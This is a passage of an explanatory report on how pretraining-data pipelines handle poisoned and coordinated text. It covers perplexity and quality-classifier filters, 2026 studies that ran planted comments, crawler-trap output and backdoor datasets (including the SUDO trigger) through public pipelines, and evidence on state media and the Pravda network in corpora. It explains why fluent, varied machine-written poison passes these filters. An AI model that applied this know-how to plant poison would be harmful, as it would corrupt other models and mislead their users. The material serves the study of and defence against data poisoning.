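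Low perplexity can also be a bad sign. The Gopher team decided against ranking pages by their likelihood under an existing model, partly because repetitive text is predictable and so ranks high. Text written by a language model also tends to score well, because the model mostly picks tokens it rates as likely, and other models tend to rate them as likely too. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that one such source of fluent but faulty text had a lower median perplexity than the filtered web text in FineWeb. A filter that removed the highest-perplexity pages would have removed more of the real pages than of the faulty ones.

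A perplexity filter would catch gibberish, but Zhang and colleagues note that published pipelines don't use one.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

Most developers who score quality today use a classifier. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Engineers collect a small set of documents that they consider good and an equal number of ordinary documents from the crawl.
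2. Software turns each document into a list of numbers.
3. A simple classifier learns to tell the two sets apart. Its output for a new page, between 0 and 1, is that page's quality score.
4. Engineers score a sample of the crawl, find the value that only the best-scoring fraction exceeds, and drop every page below it.

A perfect classifier would give a page the score p(good) / (p(good) + p(web)), where p(good) is how common such a page is among the good examples and p(web) is how common it is in the crawl. A kind of page that is four times as common among the good examples as in the crawl would score 0.8, and one that is a quarter as common would score 0.2. Neither quantity depends on whether the page is true. Gibberish is hard to classify because random tokens are rare in both sets, so the classifier was trained on few examples of them.

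The examples of good text used to train a quality classifier determine what it counts as quality. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists the examples used for several models. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of web pages. For PaLM, Google used Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and for LLaMA, Meta used pages that Wikipedia cites. Longpre and colleagues stress that they have no ground truth for quality and use the word to mean only a classifier's score, whatever a human reader would think of the page.

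*DataComp-LM* filtered its corpus, DCLM-Baseline, with a fastText classifier. The classifier learned from ELI5, a collection of answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and OpenHermes, a collection of instructions with answers written mostly by language models. It scores a page only by the words and pairs of neighbouring words the page contains, so a page stating that M favours S would get almost the same score as an otherwise identical page stating that M does not.

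The team tried more elaborate methods, including ranking pages by how likely other pages are to link to them, asking a language model whether each page was helpful, and keeping pages with low perplexity. The simple classifier did best, though models with 7 billion parameters scored between 35% and 44% on a test of general knowledge depending on how the team set up the filter. Human judgments of quality were of little help in finding good training data.

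The team started with 240 trillion tokens and kept 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%. Mohri and colleagues applied the same steps to their small sample, which had fewer duplicates to remove, and kept 2.1%. The rules had kept 13%, so deduplication and the classifier together removed about five-sixths of that. Zhang and colleagues ran the classifier on its own, and 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl scored above the cut-off.

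A different kind of classifier selected the pages in FineWeb-Edu. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes how a large language model, Llama 3 70B, rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value against a written list of criteria. A model with 110 million parameters then learned to reproduce the ratings, because running Llama 3 70B over the entire web would cost too much. The small model reads at most 512 tokens, so its score for a long page depends on only part of the text.

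Here the cut-off is a fixed score, usually 3, instead of a fixed fraction of pages. By the *DataComp-LM* team's count, FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, so the classifier kept about 9%. (Wang and colleagues deduplicated a larger edition.)

### Why an encyclopedic style scores well

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether FineWeb-Edu's classifier responds to a page's educational content or to its style. They instructed a language model to restructure 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles while keeping the original information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages rose from 2 or lower to reach the cut-off of 3. Two other classifiers of the same type showed similar effects, with 5% and 7% of pages newly passing.

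Most rewritten pages still failed, so style alone rarely gets a page past the classifier. But the classifier keeps only about a tenth of the web text it scores, so an extra 6% is a large increase. The rewriting model may also have cleaned up some of the content, and the researchers describe their numbers as approximate.

Part of the problem is the ratings that the small model learned from. The researchers asked students to rate 100 pages by the same criteria as the large model, with three students per page, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the large model's. The researchers had picked pages on which style made the most difference, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. It still suggests that the large model mistook an authoritative style for educational content, and that the small model learned to do the same.

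DCLM's classifier similarly favors instructional text, because nearly all of its good examples are explanations or answers to a request. *MiniCPM4* (2025), the report on a family of small language models, lists textbook-style writing by language models among the good examples for its classifier. A classifier trained on such examples can score machine-written prose highly simply because the prose resembles them.

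Nait Saada and colleagues filtered a large web corpus with classifiers built on several sets of good examples, kept smaller and smaller fractions of the top-scoring pages, and trained 350-million-parameter models on what remained. Stricter filtering generally improved benchmark results. But the models often became worse at predicting the good examples themselves, sometimes worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. The filter apparently helped by removing noise, and the pages it kept didn't resemble the good examples especially closely.

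The researchers then tested whether the scores reflect real quality. They argue that if one set of texts is cleaner than another, training on it should give better results even on dirty test data, because clean text is easier to learn from. They saw this pattern when they mixed clean and deliberately dirty documents, but not in the bands that the classifiers had ranked. They conclude that the scores are closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject than of quality.

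For the texts about M and S, this makes style and subject more important than accuracy. A forum answer that patiently explains how M supposedly chooses suppliers would probably score better than the sarcastic column or the buyer's complaint, although all three make the same false claim. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz scored pages from 26 subject areas and found science among the highest, so a false claim about chemistry would be more likely to pass than one about purchasing. The Dolma 3 team's method of ranking pages within each topic reduces this difference between subjects, because a page about purchasing is compared only with other pages in its topic.

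These scores don't measure whether a text is true, what its author intended, or whether other documents agree with it. To learn about truth, a classifier would need examples labeled true or false, but the makers of these classifiers labeled theirs only as good, ordinary or educational. A filter can't detect intent from the text, because an honest columnist who was mistaken about M could have written the same words as one whom S had paid. Agreement can't affect the scores because the filters score each page separately.

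### What the filters still accomplish

Many planted pages will fail these filters, as most ordinary pages do. If the 300 planted texts passed at the same rate as ordinary English web pages, DCLM's classifier alone would leave about 34 of them. The planter would then need about nine times as many pages to get 300 through. The rules or deduplication would also remove some of the remaining texts.

But the filters remove pages based on quality, and someone who plants text has a reason to write it well. The filters block the easiest methods, such as keyword spam and pages assembled by a simple program. Before language models could write good prose, this was a considerable obstacle, especially for distributed poison. Repeated-copy poison takes one good paragraph, while same-claim poison takes 300 different ones, and someone had to write each of them well enough to pass the filters.

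Language models have removed most of the effort of writing varied documents. Two academics, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, used Qwen 2.5 72B, a model that anyone can download, to restyle 100,000 pages for their experiment. That is more than 300 times the number of texts in the plot about M and S. Such models also tend to write in complete sentences, with predictable wording and an explanatory tone, which quality filters score highly. The filters therefore protect corpora better against careless or old-fashioned poison than against fluent poison, and they probably no longer make varied poison much harder to produce than repeated poison.

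If engineers keep a fixed top fraction of pages, a large amount of fluent machine-written text raises the score that every page needs, planted or not. If they set a fixed minimum score, such as FineWeb-Edu's 3, the filter keeps any of that text scoring at least the minimum. Neither method is stricter on a planted page than on a genuine one in the same style.

Developers may also have less reason to filter strictly in the future. Mohri and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl with and without filtering. On their 670-million-token sample, models of 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered text than on any of five filtered versions if they were trained long enough. The researchers project that the same would hold for the whole 240-trillion-token pool at about 10³⁰ computing operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training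 runs they know of, so filtering still helps at today's scale. If developers did stop filtering, the planted pages that filters now remove by accident would enter the training data.

Mohri and colleagues expect that false text that looks identical to good text would do harm at any scale, but they believe there is little of it. To check, they searched Common Crawl for pages on exam questions in four subjects, such as astronomy and world religions, and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one. This is reassuring about the errors people make without coordination. But the pages date from before 2023, when fluent machine-written text was still scarce on the web, and answers to exam questions are not the kind of claim that someone like S's promoter would pay to plant.

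## What happened when poisoned text was run through real pipelines?

Until recently, the case that fluent poison would pass these filters rested mostly on reasoning from how the filters work. In 2026 two teams tested it. Graf and colleagues put simulated comments into archived web pages and ran the pages through the steps of Dolma 3. Zhang and colleagues collected the output of three tools that opponents of AI crawlers have put on the web, and ran it through four public pipelines. Together they measured most of the steps that the plot about M and S depends on, though neither team planted one claim in many wordings.

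### Comments on other people's pages

Someone planting poisoned text doesn't need their own website, because many sites accept text from strangers. Graf and colleagues searched 100 archive files from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found 372,883 pages with a comment system. Of those, 84,429 had a form that let visitors post without an account. Pages open to comments made up 3.4% of the crawl.

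Posting on real sites could have harmed their owners, so the team simulated the comments. They also installed common blogging software on their own machines and confirmed that a comment posted there appeared in both the crawled page and the extracted text.

Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. Three successive rounds of Dolma 3's filtering then kept 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of what reached them, which leaves 5.5%. Multiplying all the rates gives the chance that a page drawn at random from the crawl both accepts a comment and carries it into the corpus:

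0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.0013

The paper's rates multiply to 0.13%. Its introduction gives 0.15%, but the difference is too small to matter.

The 0.13% figure understates the method's effectiveness because it includes pages that accept no comments, where nobody would try to post. A comment on an open page has a 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, chance of reaching the corpus. If someone posted the 300 texts about M and S under 300 different articles, about 12 would get through.

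Dolma 3's 104 snapshots averaged about 2.4 billion pages each, so 0.13% is about 3 million pages per snapshot. This is an upper limit that assumes somebody commented on every open page and no site owner noticed. Graf and colleagues conclude that the method could exceed the doses known to change a model's behaviour. They also note that they may have counted too many pages as open, because they checked only the page's code and couldn't see protections that run on a site's server.

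Dolma 3 removed about 94% of the planted comments and 93% of the comments that real visitors had left, of which 7.2% survived. Filtering this strict reduces the amount of poison but hardly changes its proportion among the remaining comments, because it removes honest text at nearly the same rate.

### The filter scores the host page

Deduplication made no difference to whether the comments survived. A comment is too small a part of a page to make two pages near-duplicates, and a 40-word English comment is only about half as long as the shortest passage that Dolma 3 deletes as a repeat. An attacker who pasted the same comment 300 times would therefore probably lose no more to deduplication than one who wrote 300 different comments.

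The quality classifier also scores whole pages. A 40-word comment under an 800-word article makes up less than 5% of the words, so the article's quality determines whether the comment passes, however well or badly the comment is written.

According to *Olmo 3*, the classifier's examples of good text came from the two collections that DCLM used and two collections of conversations with chatbots. The negative examples were 30 gigabytes of web pages that had already passed rule-based filters. These examples did not train the classifier to tell whether a page had one author or many, and it was not designed to separate an article from the comments below it.

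In one example published by Graf and colleagues, a planted comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The software filed the page under education and jobs and gave it a quality score of about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The page still passed, because the cut-off for that topic was about 0.00001. The cut-off can be this low because Dolma 3 ranks pages against others on the same topic, and a page only has to avoid the bottom of the ranking.

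The team also revised their texts over several rounds against the public filters, but this did not significantly raise survival. The rest of the page largely determines the score, so better wording probably could not help much.

### Advertisements don't get through

Advertising networks also place outsiders' text on other people's pages, so Graf and colleagues tested them too. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. In 92.9% of the slots, the archived page held only an empty placeholder, because the advertisement loads when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts.

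Some crawlers run scripts, so the team fetched 10,000 of the pages again with a full browser. Most of the slots now filled, but 75.9% of them showed the advertisement in a separate frame, whose contents aren't part of the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but a manual check found only the network's own suggested links and stray pieces of code, and nothing written by an advertiser.

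This protection is accidental, because advertising networks isolate advertisements for reasons unrelated to training data, and text extraction then discards them. The result applies to automatically placed advertisements. The team did not study sponsored articles that a site's owner publishes as ordinary text.

All of these rates come from one pipeline, Dolma 3, which the team could use because it is open. They warn that other pipelines may give different results. They then had a model rewrite poisoned pages, and they trained small models on known doses of poison.

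### Text from tools that target crawlers

Zhang and colleagues studied material already on the web rather than simulated comments. Some site owners serve generated pages to unwanted crawlers. Two of the tools in the study, Nepenthes and Iocaine, are crawler traps, which offer an endless supply of linked pages to use up a crawler's time. Nepenthes fills its pages with text from a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word according to which words tended to follow the previous ones in some sample text. The text is plausible for a few words at a time but makes no sense as a whole. Iocaine's pages contain little besides titles, links and strings of words.

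The third tool, Poison Fountain, is meant to damage the models. It is a web service that writes a new piece of text or code for every request, and site owners can forward crawlers' requests to it. In a sample of 50 of its texts, 41 were written as technical documentation and 7 as news.

The team collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026, and 98% of them were unique, so deduplication can do very little against material like this. They classified 968 responses as text and 1,003 as code, and set aside the remaining 29, which were mixed or unreadable.

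Poison Fountain's documents are as varied as those of a distributed poison, but they have no message in common. Each error that the team's reviewers confirmed occurred exactly once in the 2,000 documents. The study therefore measures whether pipelines stop varied false text. Hundreds of documents that assert the same falsehood would affect a model differently, but the filters would treat them the same way because they score pages one at a time.

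To estimate how much of the output was false, three researchers read a sample of 322 documents and marked those with an invented programming function, a misused real one, a false factual claim or broken logic. Their judgments agreed closely. They found at least one such defect in 68% of the documents (66.5% for code and 69.6% for text). One news item reported on a baseball team that doesn't exist. One program had two branches swapped, so it discarded values it should have saved.

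The reviewers found no defect in the remaining third of the documents. A Poison Fountain document that survives a pipeline is therefore not always harmful, and the survival rates below include both harmful and harmless documents.

### Survival next to ordinary text

For text, the team reproduced three pipelines: FineWeb, DCLM, and C4, an older Google web corpus with comparatively simple rules. To see how the poisons' survival rates compared with those of other text, they also ran 1,904 unfiltered pages from six 2026 Common Crawl snapshots, pages already in FineWeb, and genuine documentation from seven open-source software projects.

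| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw pages that pass the language check | 33.2% | 46.8% | not given |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Nepenthes, imitating books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
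| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

All three pipelines discard non-English pages at once. Poison Fountain writes in English, but only 28.1% of the raw web pages were in English, so FineWeb and C4 seem to favor the poison in the first two rows. The third row makes the fairer comparison, with other English pages. FineWeb kept a much smaller share of the Poison Fountain text than of those pages (13.0% against 33.2%), while C4 kept about the same share of each (50.8% against 46.8%).

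The DCLM column is weaker evidence than it looks. A rate of 0.1% of 968 texts is one document, and 0.2% of 1,904 raw pages is three or four, so the difference between the rates is not meaningful. The reproduction of DCLM's pipeline also seems too strict. The original pipeline kept 1.6% of the tokens in its crawl, about eight times the share of raw pages that survived here. Counting tokens instead of pages could explain part of this gap, since longer pages may pass more often, but probably not all of it. The FineWeb reproduction seems too strict as well, since it kept only 84.8% of the pages that had already passed FineWeb's original pipeline.

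The FineWeb steps removed nearly all the technical documentation, whether genuine or poisoned. They kept 0.3% of the genuine documentation and 1.6% of the Poison Fountain texts in the same style. Gopher's rule that at least four words in five must contain a letter caused 97.2% of the rejections of Poison Fountain's texts. Technical documentation often fails this rule because it is full of numbers, symbols and snippets of code.

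Documentation made up about four-fifths of the sampled texts and almost none of it passed, so most of the 13.0% that survived must have been something else, such as the fake news items. A rough calculation suggests that the FineWeb steps kept more than half of those other texts. The sample is small, but it is clear enough that false text in plain prose survived far more often than false text with many symbols.

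### Defects before and after filtering

The reviewers read 158 texts in the audit and found 69.6% of them defective. The FineWeb steps kept 27 of these texts, of which 23 (85.2%) were defective. With only 27 documents, the true rate after filtering could lie between 67.5% and 94.1%, so the rise may be chance. There is no sign that the steps removed defective documents more often than sound ones.

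The result was clearer for code, nearly all of which survived. The team used the pipeline for StarCoder2, a model for writing programs. This pipeline removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, and files with overly long lines or too few letters and digits. It kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of 2,000 ordinary files from 104 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub and 95.3% of files from an already curated code corpus. Among the audited files, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% after.

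Stricter automatic checks would not have helped much. Software could parse 99.7% of the Poison Fountain code, and only 3.0% of the code tried to load a component that the software couldn't find, compared with 10.0% of the files in the curated corpus. The errors were in what the programs did, and finding them requires reading or running the code.

The 93.6% result for code assumes that somebody uploads Poison Fountain's code to public repositories, the source of StarCoder2's data. Poison Fountain itself sends the code to web crawlers.

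### How text can score well and still fail

Zhang and colleagues also ran the scoring models on the texts without the other steps. Poison Fountain text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for pages from FineWeb, so the false text was more predictable. This was still true when the team repeated the measurement with two larger language models.

The classifiers also rated the Poison Fountain text higher than real web pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave it an average of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for FineWeb's pages. Both averages are far below the usual cut-off of 3, so FineWeb-Edu would exclude most texts of either kind. DCLM's classifier passed 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

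DCLM's classifier approved 42.6% of these texts, but DCLM's pipeline kept only 0.1%. The pipeline applies its cleaning rules first and, as Mohri and colleagues describe, runs deduplication and the classifier only on what remains. The 42.6% describes all 968 texts, most of which would have failed the rule about letters before reaching the classifier.

That rule can't be the whole explanation. FineWeb includes the same rule and kept about 126 of the 968 texts. If DCLM's rules had let through a similar number and the classifier had approved 42.6% of them, more than 50 texts would have survived, but only one did. The two steps probably reject different things. DCLM's classifier gives high scores to explanations and instructions, such as technical documentation, but the rule removes most documentation. The news items that pass the rule are not the kind of text that scores well. If this is right,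 the 0.1% survival rate depends heavily on one old rule that happens to remove Poison Fountain's most common format, and developers can't count on it to stop other fluent poison.

Iocaine is an even clearer case of a classifier passing bad pages. DCLM's classifier scored 89.7% of its pages above the cut-off, although none of them contained an article. Still, none of the pages survived, because the language check removed 93.9% of them and the rules removed the rest.

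### Nonsense in the right format

Nepenthes has the opposite profile. Its Markov chain copies the normal mix of words, symbols and stop words from real prose, so its text passes almost all of Gopher's rules. Each pipeline removed most of it at a later step. FineWeb did so with a filter its own team had added, C4 with a rule about how lines end, and DCLM with its classifier. DCLM's classifier can thus remove such pages when they reach it, although 2.0% of the Nepenthes pages survived, the highest share in the DCLM column.

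The language check again partly explains that high figure. Almost all the Nepenthes pages passed it, compared with 24.3% of raw pages. Among the pages that passed, the classifier rejected the incoherent Nepenthes text about as often as ordinary English pages.

A perplexity filter would have removed nearly all of this text if it ran after the text was extracted from the HTML. HTML code is very predictable, so a page that still contains its code gets a low perplexity even if the text is nonsense. Of the Nepenthes pages that imitate books, 68.1% passed the filter with their code in place, and 1.2% passed after text extraction.

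The team found one trap whose pages often survived the pipelines. A blogger had built it, using Markov text in a different page layout from Nepenthes. Common Crawl had archived 55 distinct pages from it, of which 38 survived the FineWeb steps and 35 the C4 steps. To find out why, the team rebuilt the layout, filled it with their own nonsense, and varied one feature of the format at a time. Survival under FineWeb's steps ranged from zero to 91.9%, although the text was always nonsense. Changes that greatly affected survival in one pipeline often made no difference in another.

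These swings are larger than any difference between true and false text in either study. A single survival rate for "poison" would be misleading, because the same sentences can survive at high or low rates depending on the page around them and the pipeline. This also makes it hard to compare kinds of poison unless everything else stays the same.

### Published attacks and their clean originals

In one test, Zhang and colleagues ran poisoned documents from three published attacks through the same filters as the clean original of each document. Any difference in survival between the two versions therefore comes from the poison.

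- The first attack consists of 445 film reviews with a rare word inserted as a trigger. The public version came from researchers who had tested a defence that deletes such words, so the team put each trigger back in its recorded place.
- TrojanPuzzle, with 180 pairs of documents, attacks models that complete programmers' code.
- The third has 2,000 pairs from the data that developers use to teach a model which answers people prefer. A trigger word, SUDO, goes with answers that comply with harmful requests.

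Film reviews with the trigger survived the pipelines exactly as often as those without it. The survival rate of poisoned code was 0 to 3.3 percentage points lower than that of clean code. For the SUDO data, the poisoned version's rate ranged from 5.9 points lower to 6.4 points higher, depending on the pipeline.

The team also applied a series of separate filters, including one for perplexity. The film reviews lost 3.4 points, all because of the perplexity filter. A small effect like this is what one would expect from a rare word in otherwise normal text. The published pipelines have no perplexity filter, so the effect disappears in practice.

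Poisoning sometimes made documents more likely to pass quality filters. Gopher's rules, applied alone, accepted the poisoned version of the TrojanPuzzle code 8 to 10 percentage points more often than the clean one, because the inserted material made short documents longer. In the SUDO data, the poison replaces a brief refusal with a full answer, and the rules also accepted the poisoned version slightly more often.

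Because the test paired poisoned texts with clean ones, it is the strongest evidence in either study that filters don't recognise poison as such. All three attacks are shared-trigger poisons, and the pipelines let them through about as readily as the clean texts. The attacks have proven effects on models, but their designers aimed them at later or more specialised training, and the documents are not typical web pages. The test shows how filters treat such texts but not whether the attacks would work in pretraining.

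### Copied and reworded versions of one claim

No one has published the most direct test of whether curation favours varied poison. The test would be to post a single claim as 300 identical copies and as 300 different wordings, then run both sets through the same curation steps. It would need little compute because it involves no model training.

The published rates allow a guess at the result. Suppose the 300 texts about M and S are full English pages that all appear in one crawl, and that they pass FineWeb's steps about a third of the time, as ordinary English pages do. About 100 of the 300 reworded texts would survive. If the planter used 300 identical copies instead, the rules would pass all or none of them, and deduplication would cut any that passed to one. The planter would then have about a one-in-three chance of getting a single page into the corpus.

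If the same texts are short comments under other people's articles, the 4% rate from Dolma 3 leaves about 12 of them whether or not they are copies, so rewording them would not help the planter. Rewording would help only with text that takes up most of a page, or with a passage long enough for the software to remove separately.

A little evidence on whole pages comes from Common Crawl. The blogger's trap reused a small pool of texts, and deduplication reduced its 179 captures to 55 distinct documents. Nepenthes and Poison Fountain wrote new text each time, and deduplication removed only 16 of their 525 captures. This fits the guess that varied documents are more likely to survive deduplication, although none of these tools was trying to spread a claim.

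These results may not hold for commercial pipelines. Graf and colleagues tested one public pipeline and Zhang and colleagues tested four, but a large developer may run stricter deduplication, a perplexity filter or undisclosed checks. Zhang and colleagues also measured only the share of Poison Fountain's output that would reach a corpus, and trained no models on what survived. The 2,000 documents have so little in common that their effect on a model may be very different from that of 2,000 documents making the same false claim.

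## Have coordinated or poisoned texts reached real training corpora?

Both 2026 studies ran text through researchers' own copies of public pipelines. Text generated in bulk or scripted by a government has also appeared in real web archives and training corpora.

Reports about such text often merge three findings. A page may be in a crawl, most of which the pipelines throw away. It may be in a cleaned corpus that a developer could train on. Or a chatbot may find it through a live web search, even if it was never in any training data. If the 300 texts about M and S went online tonight, a chatbot with web search could repeat their claim tomorrow, long before any model had trained on them.

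### Generated pages in Common Crawl

Zhang and colleagues checked whether crawlers store the output of anti-crawler tools. They gathered 173 candidate web addresses from Reddit and kept the eight that users had disclosed as sources of generated pages. Common Crawl held no generated text from five of these. One blocked AI crawlers, one assembled its pages in the visitor's browser, one only told the crawler to slow down, one served ordinary blog posts, and one was not in the archive. Common Crawl had captured generated text from the other three, but the tools' own developers ran those sites, so the captures don't show that many site owners have installed such tools.

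In the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl made 704 captures from the three addresses:

| Source | How it produces text | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain feed | New text for every request | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | Different text at every address | 511 | 495 |
| Blogger's trap | A small pool of pages, reused under many addresses | 179 | 55 |
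| Total | | 704 | 564 |

Deduplication therefore removes 3% of the captures from Poison Fountain and Nepenthes and 69% of those from the blogger's trap, where one page appeared under 13 addresses.

The Nepenthes maze's varied text still did worse overall, because of the page formats. FineWeb's processing steps kept only about 15 of the maze's 495 documents, but 38 of the blogger's 55. The blogger's trap would have put more than twice as many documents into the corpus, from about a third as many captures.

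The total of 564 leaves out 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, because no Reddit post had disclosed them. There may be more that nobody can find. The team tried to trace Poison Fountain's output by searching for distinctive strings, but gave up because the only strings that recurred were real names and licence texts that appear all over the web. They could count only pages from addresses they already knew, and anyone looking for a distributed poison would have the same difficulty.

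### One page in FineWeb

Zhang and colleagues then searched FineWeb itself. The released corpus ends with a June 2025 crawl, so it can't contain the 2026 captures, but Common Crawl had also stored 53 pages from the Nepenthes maze in four 2025 crawls. The team searched the more than 443 million documents that FineWeb had kept from two of those crawls, which together held 36 of the 53 pages.

They found one maze page. Its text is nonsense about "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with 0.985 confidence. The timestamp matches Common Crawl's capture to the second, so there is little doubt about where the page came from.

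One surviving page is also about what we would expect, since 34 of the captures came from the same crawl and FineWeb's steps keep about 3% of such pages. With a count this small, the agreement could be luck. The page is harmless, but it shows that generated text can get from a website into a released corpus without anyone noticing.

### Scripted news in a cleaned corpus

Government-controlled news is a far larger body of coordinated text. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a cleaned, open corpus that combines five collections of web text. The researchers write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence that governments were trying to influence models. On that evidence, the articles are not poison, which requires that intent, but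 a pipeline treats identical text the same way whatever the motive.

*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, one of the study's companion pages, describes how the researchers searched CulturaX for text similar to state-scripted news articles and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. They cut each of CulturaX's 189.5 million Chinese-language documents into five-word runs and computed the cosine similarity between its runs and those of the known articles. A document counted as a match if its highest similarity was at least 0.2. By this measure, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents containing keywords about the Party's plenums, 24% matched.

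A threshold of 0.2 is very low for deduplication. Two 500-word articles reach it if they share one passage of about 100 words. Their Jaccard similarity would be about 0.11, and FineWeb's MinHash setting would have a chance of about one in three million of catching such a pair. The matches could therefore range from full reprints of a scripted article to pages that quote a paragraph of it, possibly to criticise it. Near-duplicate removal would reduce the reprints to a few copies but leave the partial quotations, though a method that looks for long repeated passages would cut out the shared paragraph.

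The matching detects copied wording, so it would miss an article that makes the government's case in fresh words. The team also tested commercial models, whose training data is secret, by giving them the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed the phrases 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as phrases from general web text. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete them at substantially higher rates. These completions are good evidence that the wording reached commercial training data. But this test also relies on copied wording, so it would have no phrase to check if 300 documents each worded a claim differently.

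*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports an experiment in which Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, received additional pretraining on scripted state media, unscripted state-controlled media, or general web text from CulturaX. After 6,400 scripted documents, the model's answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the baseline model's in about 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. All three kinds of text moved the answers in the same direction, but the scripted articles moved them most.

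The researchers advise caution, because recently added documents tend to influence a model more. The experiment also can't show whether repeated wording made the scripted articles more effective, because they probably also differed from the other texts in subject and tone.

### The same article in crawl after crawl

Counting pages by web address avoids the dependence on wording. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) used a list of outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence, from independent broadcasters such as the BBC to state-controlled ones such as RT. They found that FineWeb and FineWeb-2 had kept 118 million pages from these outlets' websites. The English pages made up 0.2% to 0.6% of what FineWeb kept from each crawl. Many of the pages presumably report sport or weather, so these figures measure how much text came from the outlets, not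 how much of it was propaganda.

The English part has 79 million pages but only 21 million distinct URLs, so FineWeb contains each page nearly four times on average. The team checked 3,000 articles with repeated URLs and found that the copies were identical in 59% of cases and differed slightly in headers, footers or layout in the rest. The copies remain because FineWeb's developers deduplicated each crawl separately. In the multilingual FineWeb-2, merging repeated URLs reduced the count only from 39 million to 37 million.

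A small amount of coordinated text makes up a larger share of a corpus when there is little other text. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. Among English state media pages, the share from state-controlled rather than editorially independent outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last part of this rise mainly to independent outlets blocking crawlers. The balance of a corpus can therefore shift towards one side even if that side publishes no more than before.

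### The Pravda network in the crawl

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, looks more like an attempt to poison models than any other known case. Its roughly 150 sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studied the network, named the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", but its researchers describe the aim only as a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

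The network mostly republishes other people's text. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, traced the articles to Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, among others. If several English sites post the same article, near-duplicate removal should leave one page per crawl. But the sites publish in several languages, and a translation shares no wording with the original, so a separate copy would remain in each language. Well under 3.6 million articles could therefore survive, although many different pro-Russian stories would still pass as varied text.

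*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), has the best count of what crawlers have stored. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that LLM training data "has already been compromised", but for the Pravda network it examined only the crawl and did not count how many pages any pipeline had kept. Someone could check FineWeb's 2025 crawls for the site's address, as Li and colleagues did for state outlets.

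Two cases in the same investigation show that counting a campaign's pages in a web crawl does not establish whether a model trained on them. Common Crawl archived an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine at least 17 times in 2023. When DFRLab gave the opening of that article to Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the model continued it almost word for word. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, which is DFRLab's interpretation, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, since models mostly memorise text they have seen many times. Recall tests are therefore better at detecting repeated copies than varied text.

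At least one developer has added filtering by topic to the usual steps for Russian-language data, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model. The developer reasoned that Russian law suppresses other views, so agreement among Russian web pages on the filtered topics is not evidence of a real consensus.

### What chatbots retrieve

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's narratives in 33% of their answers to its test questions. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data". A chatbot could repeat a claim from either its training data or text it retrieved.

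Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute NewsGuard's 33% figure. They object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, chose obscure ones, and counted answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as false. They put 13 questions to four chatbots with web search, four times in each of two countries, and got 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% (34 answers) linked to the Pravda network, usually while calling the claim disputed or unverified.

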